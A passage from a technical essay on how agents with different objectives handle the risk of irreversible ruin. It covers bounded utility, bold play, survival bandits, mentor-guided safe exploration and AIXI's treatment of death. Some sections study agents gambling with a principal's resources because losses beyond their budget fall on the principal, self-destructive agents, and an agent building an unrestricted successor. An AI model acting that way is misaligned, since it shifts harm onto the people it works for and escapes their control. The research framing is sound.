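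A bounded utility function also caps the acceptable risk however large the prize, which neither a finite penalty nor the logarithm could do. An agent with K at 100 that already has 10,000 Earths has 99% of the highest possible utility, so it refuses any risk of ruin above about 1%. With only one Earth, the same agent would accept a 98% risk for a large enough prize. Samuelson found a similar pattern in repeated investment. If utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, the best strategy is usually bolder than Kelly's when the investor is poor and more cautious when the investor is rich. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious while there is only one Earth to lose has to choose the function with that in mind.

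### The delivery robot

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to agents that learn from reward. In its opening example, a robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

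This is case A with different numbers, and long-run average reward correctly favors the safe route for the same reason. Over an unlimited run, the safe route averages 80 per trip, while the direct route averages 0.

Baumann and colleagues nevertheless argue that average reward does not solve the problem of ergodicity, because it still takes an expectation. They are right about their example, the coin toss with the change in wealth as the reward. For any fixed number of rounds, the expected average reward is highest when the player stakes everything. As the number of rounds grows, it tends to infinity for every positive stake, so the limit does not distinguish staking a quarter from staking everything. Along almost any single history, however, the average reward of a player who stakes a quarter grows without limit, while a player who stakes everything loses the initial wealth and then has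 nothing more to gain or lose, so the average goes to 0.

The robot and the coin toss are therefore different problems, though both are called non-ergodic. For the robot, the expectation is misleading only because it covers a single trip. An expectation over the whole run agrees with what happens to each robot. In the coin toss, a longer run widens the gap between the expectation and what happens to individual players.

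One of the paper's own theorems confirms this. Suppose a process has finitely many states, does not move in a fixed cycle, and has a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states that it ends up in and never leaves. Then the average over many agents at a late time equals the average along one agent's history. If each trip counts as one step, the robot on the direct route has two states, working and destroyed. It is eventually destroyed and stays that way, so the destroyed state is the only recurrent class. The theorem therefore applies, and both averages are 0. On the safe route the robot never leaves the working state, and both averages are 80. Baumann and colleagues say that absorbing states break ergodicity because the agent cannot get from every state to every other, but this theorem does not require that it can.

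The theorem doesn't cover the coin toss, because wealth has no upper limit and the process therefore has infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. It doesn't cover double or nothing either. That game has an absorbing state, as the robot's problem does, but the prize grows slightly faster than the chance of survival falls.

Absorption breaks ergodicity in case B. Accepting leads to two recurrent classes, one alive and one ruined, so the expected average matches no actual history. In a related example, Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that may start work in a small town or a big city, where the risks differ. They recommend that it learn the best policy for wherever it finds itself. An agent in case B cannot do that, because it has to choose before the draw.

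### What would settle the dispute

Experiments can settle which theory better describes human behaviour. In the coin toss, growth maximisation predicts that everyone who understands the game and expects to play for a long time will stake about a quarter of their wealth. Expected utility theory predicts that people's stakes will differ, but that each person's choices will fit one utility function whether gains add or multiply. Researchers could test the same people on both versions of the game, with stakes large enough to matter, and then give them Toda's problem of saving and spending.

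For an agent's designer, some of the disagreement comes down to facts about the agent's situation, such as whether its gains add or multiply and whether it shares its losses. Suppose several players stake everything on separate coin tosses, then pool their money and divide it equally after each round. Two players still lose about 0.2% per round, but three gain 1.6%, and a very large group gains nearly the full 5%. Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that expectations can matter to a group that shares resources. Samuelson made the same point about insurance in 1963, arguing that an insurer's owners become safer by dividing the same risks among more people, not by insuring more ships. But pooling doesn't protect a group against an event that ruins every member at once.

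Measurement cannot show whether an agent ought to care about its growth rate or its final wealth. In case B, averaging over time still leaves the agent to compare a p chance of 0 and a 1 − p chance of 1.2 with a certain 1. It needs a rule for weighing the two outcomes, and the dynamics do not supply one.

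## When no action is safe

In case C ruin is certain over an unlimited run, so neither the ruin probability nor average reward without its tie-breaking terms can distinguish Safe from Risky. The agent needs a finer measure of how well it avoids ruin. Several measures rank Safe above Risky in case C, but they give different rankings when an agent is already close to ruin, and some of them favour desperate gambles.

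### Four ways to break the tie

The simplest measure is the probability of ruin within a fixed horizon. Over 1,000 steps, this is 9.5% for Safe and 63% for Risky. The measure ignores ruin after the horizon, and moving the horizon forward after every step doesn't fix this, because by the time a later ruin falls within the horizon, it may be too late to avoid it.

A fixed horizon causes a different problem if the agent maximises its reward over the 1,000 steps and ruin carries no penalty. A ruined agent then loses only the rewards still to come, and fewer of these remain as the end approaches. In case C, this agent plays Safe at first and switches to Risky for the last 205 steps.

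Expected survival time can be calculated without choosing a horizon, and it is ten times as long under Safe. But a small chance of a very long life can dominate the average. An agent that maximises expected survival time prefers a 1% chance of surviving for 200,000 steps, with immediate ruin otherwise, to surviving for 1,000 steps with certainty.

An agent can also look for the policy with the lowest long-run hazard. Champagnat and Claisse (2016), in *On the link between infinite horizon control and quasi-stationary distributions*, study populations that are certain to die out, such as a managed endangered species. If a population survives for a long time under a fixed policy, the probabilities of its possible sizes settle into a stable pattern called the quasi-stationary distribution. The hazard is then constant, so each policy has a single long-run extinction rate.

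They arrive at the lowest extinction rate by giving later rewards more weight than earlier ones, which in case C means a discount factor γ slightly above 1. Always playing Safe is worth 1/(1 − 0.9999γ), which is finite for γ below about 1.0001. As γ approaches that limit, the value of Safe grows without bound, while the value of Risky stays below about 1,333. For any given wage, the agent refuses Risky once γ is close enough to the limit. Reward matters only between policies that share the lowest extinction rate, so this is a lexicographic objective with the long-run hazard in place of the ruin probability. It has the same weakness, since a negligible difference in hazard outweighs any reward.

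The long-run hazard also leaves out early ruin. Suppose a gamble ruins the agent at once with probability 99% and otherwise halves its hazard for good. The gamble lowers the long-run hazard, which depends only on the runs that survive. The assumptions of Champagnat and Claisse exclude such a gamble, because a surviving population in their model can always reach any size from any other.

The fourth measure is the probability of reaching a safe target before ruin. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) consider problems such as flying an aircraft to its destination without a collision. The best achievable chance of success is 1 at the target and 0 after ruin. In any other state, it equals the expected chance one step later under the best available action. They prove that a fixed rule based only on the current state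 achieves this best chance if some continuity conditions hold and every policy eventually ends in the target or in ruin. The last condition fails if the agent can put off the attempt forever.

Suppose the agent in case C can buy permanent safety once it has earned 1,000 units. Safe reaches that total in 1,000 steps with probability 90%, and Risky reaches it in 834 steps with probability 43%. The agent is in effect choosing the action with the lower hazard per unit of reward, so it would choose Risky if Risky paid more than about 10 units per step, the same threshold as under total reward.

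### Bold play

A target can make a large gamble the best way to avoid ruin. Suppose a player has 50, needs 100, and can make even-money bets that each win with probability 0.45. With bold play, the player always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. From 50 this takes a single bet, which succeeds 45% of the time. If the player instead bets one unit at a time, the formulas in Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* give a 0.004% chance of reaching the target, and play lasts 500 games on average.

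Bold play succeeds more often than unit bets because it stakes less in total, and the player loses an average of 10% of every amount staked. Bold play stakes 50, which lowers the player's expected final wealth from 50 to 45. Since the player ends with either 100 or nothing, the chance of success is 45%. Unit bets stake about 500 in total, so the player loses nearly the whole 50 on average.

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy has a higher chance of success than bold play when the game is fair or unfavourable. With the target set to 1, the chance F(x) of reaching it from a fortune of x satisfies

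F(x) = pF(2x) for x up to ½, and F(x) = p + (1 − p)F(2x − 1) above that.

From 25, the player has to win twice in a row, which has a probability of 20%. From 75, the player can lose once and still succeed, so the probability is 70%.

Other strategies do as well as bold play, and some of them look cautious. From 60, bold play stakes 40. The player could instead stake only 10 while trying to reach 100 before falling to 50, then stake everything on reaching 50. Siegrist shows that this plan has the same chance of success.

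If there is no target and the player only wants to stay in the game, unit bets are best. The player loses at least 0.1 units per game on average, so 50 units last at most 500 games on average, and unit bets reach that maximum. A player who wants to avoid ruin stakes everything when escape is possible, but as little as possible when it isn't.

In a favourable game, the advice reverses, and small bets are more likely to reach the target than bold play. At a winning probability of 0.55, unit bets take the player from 50 to 100 with probability 99.996%, against 55% for staking all 50 at once. A deadline can make bold play the better choice again. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) calculates the best stake by working backwards from the last round. A player who has 2 units, needs 4 and wins each bet with probability 0.6 should stake both units if one or two rounds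 are left, and succeeds 60% of the time. With three rounds left, staking one unit first raises the chance to 65%. Without a deadline, it is 69%.

In larger games, a compromise can save a lot of time at little risk. Ekhad and Zeilberger find that a player who wants to turn 100 into 200 at the same odds needs 500 rounds on average with unit bets. Staking roughly a tenth of current wealth cuts the average to 45 rounds and still succeeds 99.99% of the time.

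Time pressure does not always favour bold play, however. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* concerns a debtor who must repay a loan shark to survive, and whose debt grows with every bet. At some odds bold play stops being the debtor's best strategy, even though the growing debt would seem to make large stakes more attractive. Schweinsberg (2005) reports in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* that bold play remains the best strategy at even money. He also reports that when the casino limits stakes to the target divided by a whole number of at least 3, the player should still bet as boldly as the limit allows. If the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, a slightly smaller first bet is better from some starting fortunes.

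A limit on stakes guards against desperate gambling but makes escape less likely. In the unfavourable game, a limit of 10 cuts the best chance of getting from 50 to 100 from 45% to 27%. It also lengthens play from one game to an average of 23.

### Growth and decline

An agent that maximises discounted reward can also switch between caution and gambling, depending on whether its position tends to improve or worsen. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Yujiao Chen represents an agent's state as a whole number, its distance from catastrophe. The safe action changes this distance by a fixed amount. The risky action raises it with probability p and lowers it otherwise. The reward is the change in distance, and an agent that reaches zero receives a penalty and stays there. Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of parameters.

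In the growth settings, both actions increase the distance from ruin on average, and the risky one increases it more. In one example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 100, the agent takes the safe action at distances up to 30, where a single loss would be fatal. Beyond that, it always takes the risky action.

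In the decline settings, both actions reduce the distance to catastrophe on average, and the risky one reduces it more. Ruin is certain, so the agent can only delay it. In Chen's example, the safe action subtracts 16 from the distance, and the risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and subtracts 50 otherwise. The agent takes the risky action at distances up to 16 and the safe action further away. In all 69 decline settings, it takes the risky action at the distances closest to catastrophe.

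This is less reckless than it sounds, because from a distance of 16 or less the safe action causes ruin immediately, while the gamble gives the agent a 40% chance of surviving. An agent that cared only about surviving the next step would make the same choice. The same is true at a distance of 1 in every decline setting, because even the smallest decline from the safe action leads to ruin.

The gambling also depends on a large penalty (100,000 in this example). Losing 16 at every step forever adds up to 320 at a discount factor of 0.95. If the penalty were below 320, the agent would gain nothing by delaying ruin, and near catastrophe it would take the safe step, which is fatal there.

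Chen compares the results with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and to seek them when they stand to lose, and a loss affects them about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The corresponding quantity in the model is loss sensitivity, the drop in the agent's future value after a loss divided by the increase after a win. In growth settings, far from catastrophe, it approaches

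(z⁻ʳ − 1)/(1 − z), where γ(pz + (1 − p)z⁻ʳ) = 1.

Here r is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, and z is the solution between 0 and 1. The threat of ruin lowers the agent's value by an amount that shrinks with distance from ruin. A win multiplies this amount by z and a loss multiplies it by z⁻ʳ, which gives the formula. In the growth example, the loss sensitivity is 2.23. It would still be 2.14 if wins and losses were the same size, so the absorbing state accounts for most of it. The formula matched the 343 growth solutions with a median error of 0.14%.

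The resemblance to human loss aversion is limited. In the growth example, the threat of ruin shrinks by almost half for every 30 units of distance from it. Far from ruin, the threat hardly affects the agent's value, but the ratio remains 2.23 because both of its terms shrink together. The agent takes every gamble there despite its supposed loss aversion. Chen doesn't claim that the mechanism explains human behaviour, and the model has only one dimension, two actions and one boundary. A simple learning agent did reproduce the pattern without knowing the probabilities, but it needed 500,000 training episodes and started again after every ruin.

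### Agents that cannot lose more than they have

In Chen's model, a loss counts in full even if it takes the agent far below zero. Often, though, someone else bears the part of a loss that the agent can't cover. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that acts for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. Rewards go into the agent's budget, and the agent has to stop when the budget runs out. With a budget of b it can't lose more than b, so a reward of R counts for it as the larger of R and −b.

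This limited liability encourages the agent to gamble, while the prospect of future rewards encourages it to survive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget and a long horizon, it tends to choose the action that gives it the best chance of survival. With a small budget near the end, it chooses the action with the best possible gains, regardless of how bad the losses could be.

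In one example, an agent has $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With three rounds to play, starting with gold gives an expected final budget of $6.88, against $6.50 for starting with silver. An agent that maximizes its expected final budget therefore takes a 50% chance of immediate ruin on a bet with an average profit of zero. With nine or more rounds, silver is the better start.

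If the principal has to pay any debt the agent leaves, the agent's best plan for three rounds is worth only $1.25 to the principal. Choosing silver every time would give the principal $4 for certain. Making the loss on the gold coin larger doesn't help, because an agent with $1 would lose only $1 even if the loss were $1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal should instead raise the reward for good outcomes that the risky action can't produce. This works here because the silver coin has a separate outcome, but in other problems every action may risk the same bad result.

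The principal and the agent may also plan over different horizons. In another example, where an AI assistant's budget is a user's patience, the assistant stops choosing its riskiest type of answer when its horizon increases from 100 to 200 steps. A principal who cares about the long run can therefore reduce gambling by making the agent plan further ahead, though this takes more computation.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin problem to five language models available in 2025. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The researchers told the models to maximise expected returns, so the test measured calculation more than attitude to risk. They present it only as an illustration.

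A penalty for ruin that isn't deducted from the budget can stop the agent from taking the gamble. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (Veroutis and Godin, 2024) maximises the expected gain minus λ times the probability of ruin within the horizon. In the coin example, any λ above 5 makes silver the best choice in all three rounds.

They tested this objective on a survival bandit, a problem in which the agent must learn which of several options gives the most reward before its budget runs out. They ran each method 1,000 times with eight options, a starting budget of 0.5 and a horizon of 500 steps.

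| Method | Runs that survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method that ignores ruin | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
| λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Up to λ = 100, more caution also led to a larger final budget, because a ruined agent earns nothing more. Raising λ to 1,000 reduced the average budget by 5%, and the gain in survival was small enough to be due to chance. About a quarter of the runs still ended in ruin. The agent became more cautious near the end of the horizon, since it had little left to earn but still faced the full penalty for ruin. Limited liability alone makes an agent less cautious at that stage.

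Learning adds to the danger because the agent has to try options that may be bad. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) proposes a policy that explores as if its budget were small, and explores more each time the budget passes another threshold. Some policies are optimal in the sense that no other policy has a lower probability of ruin for every set of options. The proposed policy's probability of ruin stays almost as low as theirs.

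### The price of a last chance

A penalty outside the budget stops the gamble with the coins because silver is a safe alternative. It does not necessarily stop an agent from gambling when the agent is doomed anyway. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and will be ruined after 100 steps unless it wins a gamble offered at the start. With probability q, the gamble makes the agent safe forever, still earning 1 per step. Otherwise, it ruins the agent at once. A patient with a fatal disease faces a similar choice when a surgeon offers a dangerous operation.

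| Objective | Values of q at which the agent gambles |
|---|---|
| Lowest ruin probability, unlimited horizon | any above 0 |
| Longest expected survival | any above 0 |
| Average reward | any above 0 |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.999, any penalty | above 9.5% |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99, any penalty | above 63% |
| Logarithm of discounted total, γ = 0.99, 10 units banked | above 83% |
| Logarithm of discounted total, nothing banked | only if success is certain |
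| Lowest ruin probability within 50 steps | never |

The size of the penalty K doesn't affect the discounted agent's choice. Let V be the value of living forever, q the probability that the gamble succeeds, and d = γ¹⁰⁰ the weight of a reward 100 steps away. Waiting is worth (1 − d)V − dK, and gambling is worth qV − (1 − q)K, so gambling is better if q is above 1 − d. A more patient agent will gamble at a lower q, because it cares more about what happens after step 100.

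An agent that minimises its probability of ruin would give up 100 certain steps of survival for a one-in-a-million chance of permanent safety, and so would a lexicographic agent. A 10% limit on the probability of ruin allows the gamble only if q, the chance of permanent safety, is at least 90%. If q is lower, neither option meets the limit, and the designer has to specify what the agent should do.

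Objectives that make an agent reject long shots can also make it reject good chances of escape. At γ = 0.99, the discounted agent turns down a 60% chance of permanent safety. The agent with a 50-step horizon turns down even a 99% chance, because it ignores ruin beyond those 50 steps.

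## When the agent does not know what is ruinous

Every agent so far has known which actions can ruin it and how likely each is to do so. A real agent usually has to learn this, and it cannot learn by being ruined, because it could not then use what it learned. A trap is a state or action that leads irreversibly to ruin and that the agent cannot recognise beforehand.

Suppose the agent in case A assigns probability w to Risky having a hazard of 0.001, and otherwise believes Risky is harmless. At γ = 0.999, playing Risky forever is worth about 600 if the hazard is real and 1,200 if it isn't, while Safe is worth 1,000. The agent therefore plays Risky if w is below about one third. Once it starts, it never stops, because each step it survives lowers w. If the hazard is real, the agent is then certain to be ruined eventually. If w starts above one third, the agent always plays Safe and never learns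 whether Risky is harmless.

An agent that maximises long-run average reward refuses every known hazard in case A, but it is less strict about an uncertain one. Playing Risky forever now averages 0 with probability w and 1.2 otherwise. This is case B with w in place of p, so the agent plays Risky whenever w is below one in six. An agent that minimises its probability of ruin still refuses Risky for every positive w, but the same rule would stop it from trying almost anything new.

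### Two environments that look the same

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example in which no amount of care helps. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, a and b are swapped.

Learning is usually measured by regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy for the environment minus that of the agent. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in before its first action. If it starts with action a with probability x, its regret over T steps is at least about (1 − x)T in the first environment and xT in the second. These bounds add up to T, so the regret is at least about T/2 in one of the environments. Learning theorists want regret per step to approach zero as T grows, but here it stays at about one half or more in the worse environment.

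A different objective would not help. If the agent thinks both environments are equally likely, all five objectives rank a and b equally, and the agent has a 50% chance of ruin whichever it picks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Some researchers avoid the problem by redefining regret so that it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell counts as successful because every action there is equally good.

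### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show the consequences of this forgiving standard in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current situation.

Suppose such an agent tries some plan n times and then gives it up. There is another computable environment that behaves identically up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it would also give up the plan in the second and never get that reward, which contradicts its optimality. It must therefore keep trying every computable plan, of any length, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. If one of these plans destroys the agent with probability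 at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows.

The proof assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop looking for a better one. Under that assumption, the agent is either destroyed or eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because, they argue, any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself. The label is debatable, because this outcome also includes an agent that has made itself permanently safe.

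One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can leave such questions open. In an example from the same paper, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or always gives 0. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that always taking action 0 has a value of 0.5, trying action 1 at the start raises the agent's expected value to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that action 1 will never give a reward. Another try then has a value of at most 0.46, which is less than action 0 offers, so the agent never tries action 1 again. It may be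 missing a better reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given what happens to agents that never stop trying.

### Asking for help

In Kosoy's mirrored environments, a single piece of advice solves the problem. Her agent can let an adviser choose the action at any step and observe the choice. The adviser must never enter a trap, and must take the best long-run action with at least some small probability. Any action the adviser takes is therefore safe, and the agent can repeat it.

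In larger problems, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. At regular intervals it draws one at random, with probability proportional to how likely it thinks each one is, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, the action could be a trap, and the agent delegates the step to the adviser. It drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

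With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the regret grows no faster than H^(3/4) and the number of delegations no faster than H^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long multiplies the bound on regret by 1,000 and the bound on delegations by only 10. The agent will learn to do better than a mediocre adviser, such as one that chooses at random among safe actions. But the true hypothesis has to be on the agent's list, and the bounds grow quickly as the list gets longer.

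Cohen and colleagues drop the finite list. Their agent, Mentee, defers to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Eventually it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of deferring goes to 0. They tested an approximate version on a 10-by-10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that reduced reward by 30 per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, the safety applies only to Mentee's exploration. While pursuing reward, it can still generalise badly from what it has seen and end up ruined.

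### Survival as a product

Plaut and colleagues write the chance of avoiding catastrophe directly into the objective. If μ_t is one minus the hazard at step t, the agent's chance of getting through T steps is

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The regret is the logarithm of this product with the mentor's actions minus its logarithm with the agent's own, in the same states.

When the objective is a product, the chance of catastrophe vanishes only if the total regret shrinks to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. A vanishing average regret per step, which is enough with ordinary rewards, does not ensure this. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent has a 1/√T chance of catastrophe at every step. Its average regret goes to zero as T grows, but its total regret grows like √T. At T = 10,000, the chance of catastrophe is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving every step is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If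 the chance per step is instead 1/T^(3/2), or one in a million at T = 10,000, the total regret is only 0.01 and the agent survives with probability 99%.

The comparison is between separate runs of different lengths, so it is consistent with a total that normally only goes up during a run. The agent knows T in advance and is more cautious from the start when the run is longer.

The agent never sees the hazards or even the rewards. It learns only which action the mentor would take in the states where it asks. To apply that advice in other states, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. This says that the extra hazard from using the mentor's advice in another state is at most proportional to the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest state in which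 the mentor recommended the action it is considering, and asks the mentor for help if that state is too far away.

The guarantee also requires that the mentor's policy come from a known class of limited complexity and, unless the class is simpler still, that the environment not concentrate too heavily on particular states. If a state is described by n numbers, the total regret over T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), while the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The agent therefore becomes as safe as the mentor while asking questions on a shrinking share of steps.

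The safety bound also implies high reward, because it holds for every definition of catastrophe that fits the assumptions, including the loss of good states that the mentor would have reached. Losing such a state reduces reward by at most T, so the regret in reward is at most about T times a total that shrinks to zero, and the regret per step goes to zero.

However, the agent can take extremely long to stop relying on its mentor. Ignoring constants, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to 10% after 10,000 steps if n is 1, but only after 10²² steps if n is 10. The agent also needs a perfect measure of distance between states, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to build that. And it only matches its mentor, so in case C, a mentor who plays Risky would produce an agent that plays Risky too. Kosoy's agent can outperform its adviser, but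 it relies on the number of states being finite.

### AIXI and death

AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal learner, has no mentor. It assumes that some computer program generates its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and maximises expected discounted reward over all of them. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. For example, if the only two possible observations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is assigned to neither.

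In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, after which it receives no observations and takes no actions. They prove that each policy's value is the same as if the missing probability led to an absorbing state with a reward of 0, because outcomes that never occur add nothing to an expected sum. AIXI therefore behaves like a discounted agent with no penalty on ruin, even though no one specified a value for death.

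If all rewards are zero or more, an agent of this kind that knows its environment never takes an action that means certain death, as long as a better action is available. If the rewards are shifted to the range from −1 to 0, it takes such an action whenever it can. Ordinary reward functions have the same zero-point problem, but it is harder to notice here because no state in the model represents death. The theorem for nonnegative rewards covers only certain death, not small hazards like the one in case A.

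Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest giving an agent negative rewards as a safeguard, so that it would destroy itself once it became capable enough to be a threat. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

When AIXI has to learn its environment, survival makes it overconfident. The agent in case A that starts with w = 0.3 lowers w to 0.14 after surviving 1,000 risky steps and to 0.003 after 5,000. Similarly, the theorem for AIXI shows that as long as the agent survives, its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course tends to 0, whatever the true hazard is. If the agent's initial beliefs were accurate, most survivors would be in the harmless environment, so the reasoning is sound in that sense. But where the hazard is real, every survivor draws the wrong conclusion, and only its own death could provide the evidence to correct it.

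AIXI does not develop this false confidence about actions it avoids. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI never jumps, surviving on the clifftop gives it no evidence about the fall, so it can keep believing that a jump would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

When a program stops making predictions, the probabilities it assigns to possible futures add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proposes treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, since the program has not necessarily predicted the agent's death. The agent then considers every way of distributing that probability over possible futures and values each policy by the worst case. The Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that do not add up to 1, gives this worst-case value.

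If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst future is 0 forever, and the two readings give the same values. With other rewards, the readings can disagree. In one of their examples, one action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the output ends before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Under the death reading, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the worst reward the agent considers possible is 1, so it assumes it will receive 1 per step after the output ends. Always taking the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes it.

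The ignorance reading fixes the problem with negative rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst future is −1 forever, so the agent avoids missing probability instead of seeking it. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes its behaviour. But in the example with rewards of 1 and 2, the same rule makes the agent bolder, because the worst future it allows for is a reward of 1 forever. Wyeth and Hutter say that reading the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

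### Caution and knowledge

A better objective can stop an agent from seeking its own death or exploring regardless of the risk, but the agent still cannot work out from the objective which of two untried actions is ruinous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) combines a more cautious agent with a mentor who knows what is safe.

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts with beliefs that allow for rewards as low as −L. When something happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out that it will receive −L at every step from then on. If it assigns this a probability of q, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. A mentor takes over once the agent's predicted value falls to −1. If L is a million, a q of two in a million is enough for this to happen. The agent also hands over to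 a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

They prove that the agent, when acting for itself, will never be the first to cause an event E if

L ≥ 2^(k + C),

where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Every extra bit doubles the L required. Instead of the smallest hazard that matters, as with an ordinary penalty, the designer needs to know how long a description the catastrophe requires, but doesn't have to write the description.

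The agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. However, it avoids anything new, good or bad, so it may be unable to achieve anything that no mentor could. It also cannot be computed exactly, and it might build a successor without the same restriction.

Without a mentor, the agent needs another source of knowledge. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give it an option it knows is safe. At each step, it can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to a policy whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. It also knows that committing is better than abstaining in familiar situations, and that the reward for committing changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

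Even then, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its regret per step approaches zero as T grows if every situation in a run of T steps is at distance T from the familiar. The agent would have to commit at least once to find out whether committing is beneficial, and that one attempt could cause a loss proportional to T. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, regret per step approaches zero for an agent that commits only within a trusted region and stops wherever it has evidence of harm.

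This method relies on small losses as a warning of larger ones. Case A has no such warning, because Risky yields 1.2 at every step, including the one that ruins the agent.

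## Experiments with trained agents

A trained agent may be ruined because its objective ranks the wrong policy first, or because training did not teach it to follow that objective. In the machine maintenance experiment, the first problem occurred at low penalties and the second at the highest ones. Researchers can tell the two problems apart when they know the best policy for each objective, as they do for the coin toss in which heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%.

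### A learner that loses money

Baumann and colleagues trained an agent to play this game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts a policy in small steps towards actions that earned more than expected. The agent started with 100, chose what fraction to stake, and received the change in its wealth as its reward. It did better than an agent that stakes everything, but it still ended with less than 100. A fixed stake shrinks wealth in the long run only if it is above 50%, so the agent was probably staking far more than the 25% that maximises growth.

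The fault lies in the objective, which favours staking everything, and PPO moved towards that strategy. A learner that optimised the same objective more thoroughly would have lost its money faster.

### Changing the reward or the training

One remedy is to learn a transformation of wealth from data and reward the agent for changes in the transformed quantity. The algorithm records a run, fits a curve to how the size of the rewards varies with wealth, and uses it to build a function whose changes are about equally large at every level of wealth. In the coin toss, a typical change is proportional to wealth, so the function should come out close to the logarithm without anyone specifying it. With the transformed rewards, PPO learned a winning policy. The method also improved results on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm to a target.

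The algorithm needs a whole run of rewards before it can learn the transformation, and it uses the same transformation in every state. The transformation would also leave the objective unchanged in case A. Risky yields 1.2 at every step until the agent is ruined, so the changes are already the same size at every level.

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, add the growth rate to the usual objective instead. Their agent maximises

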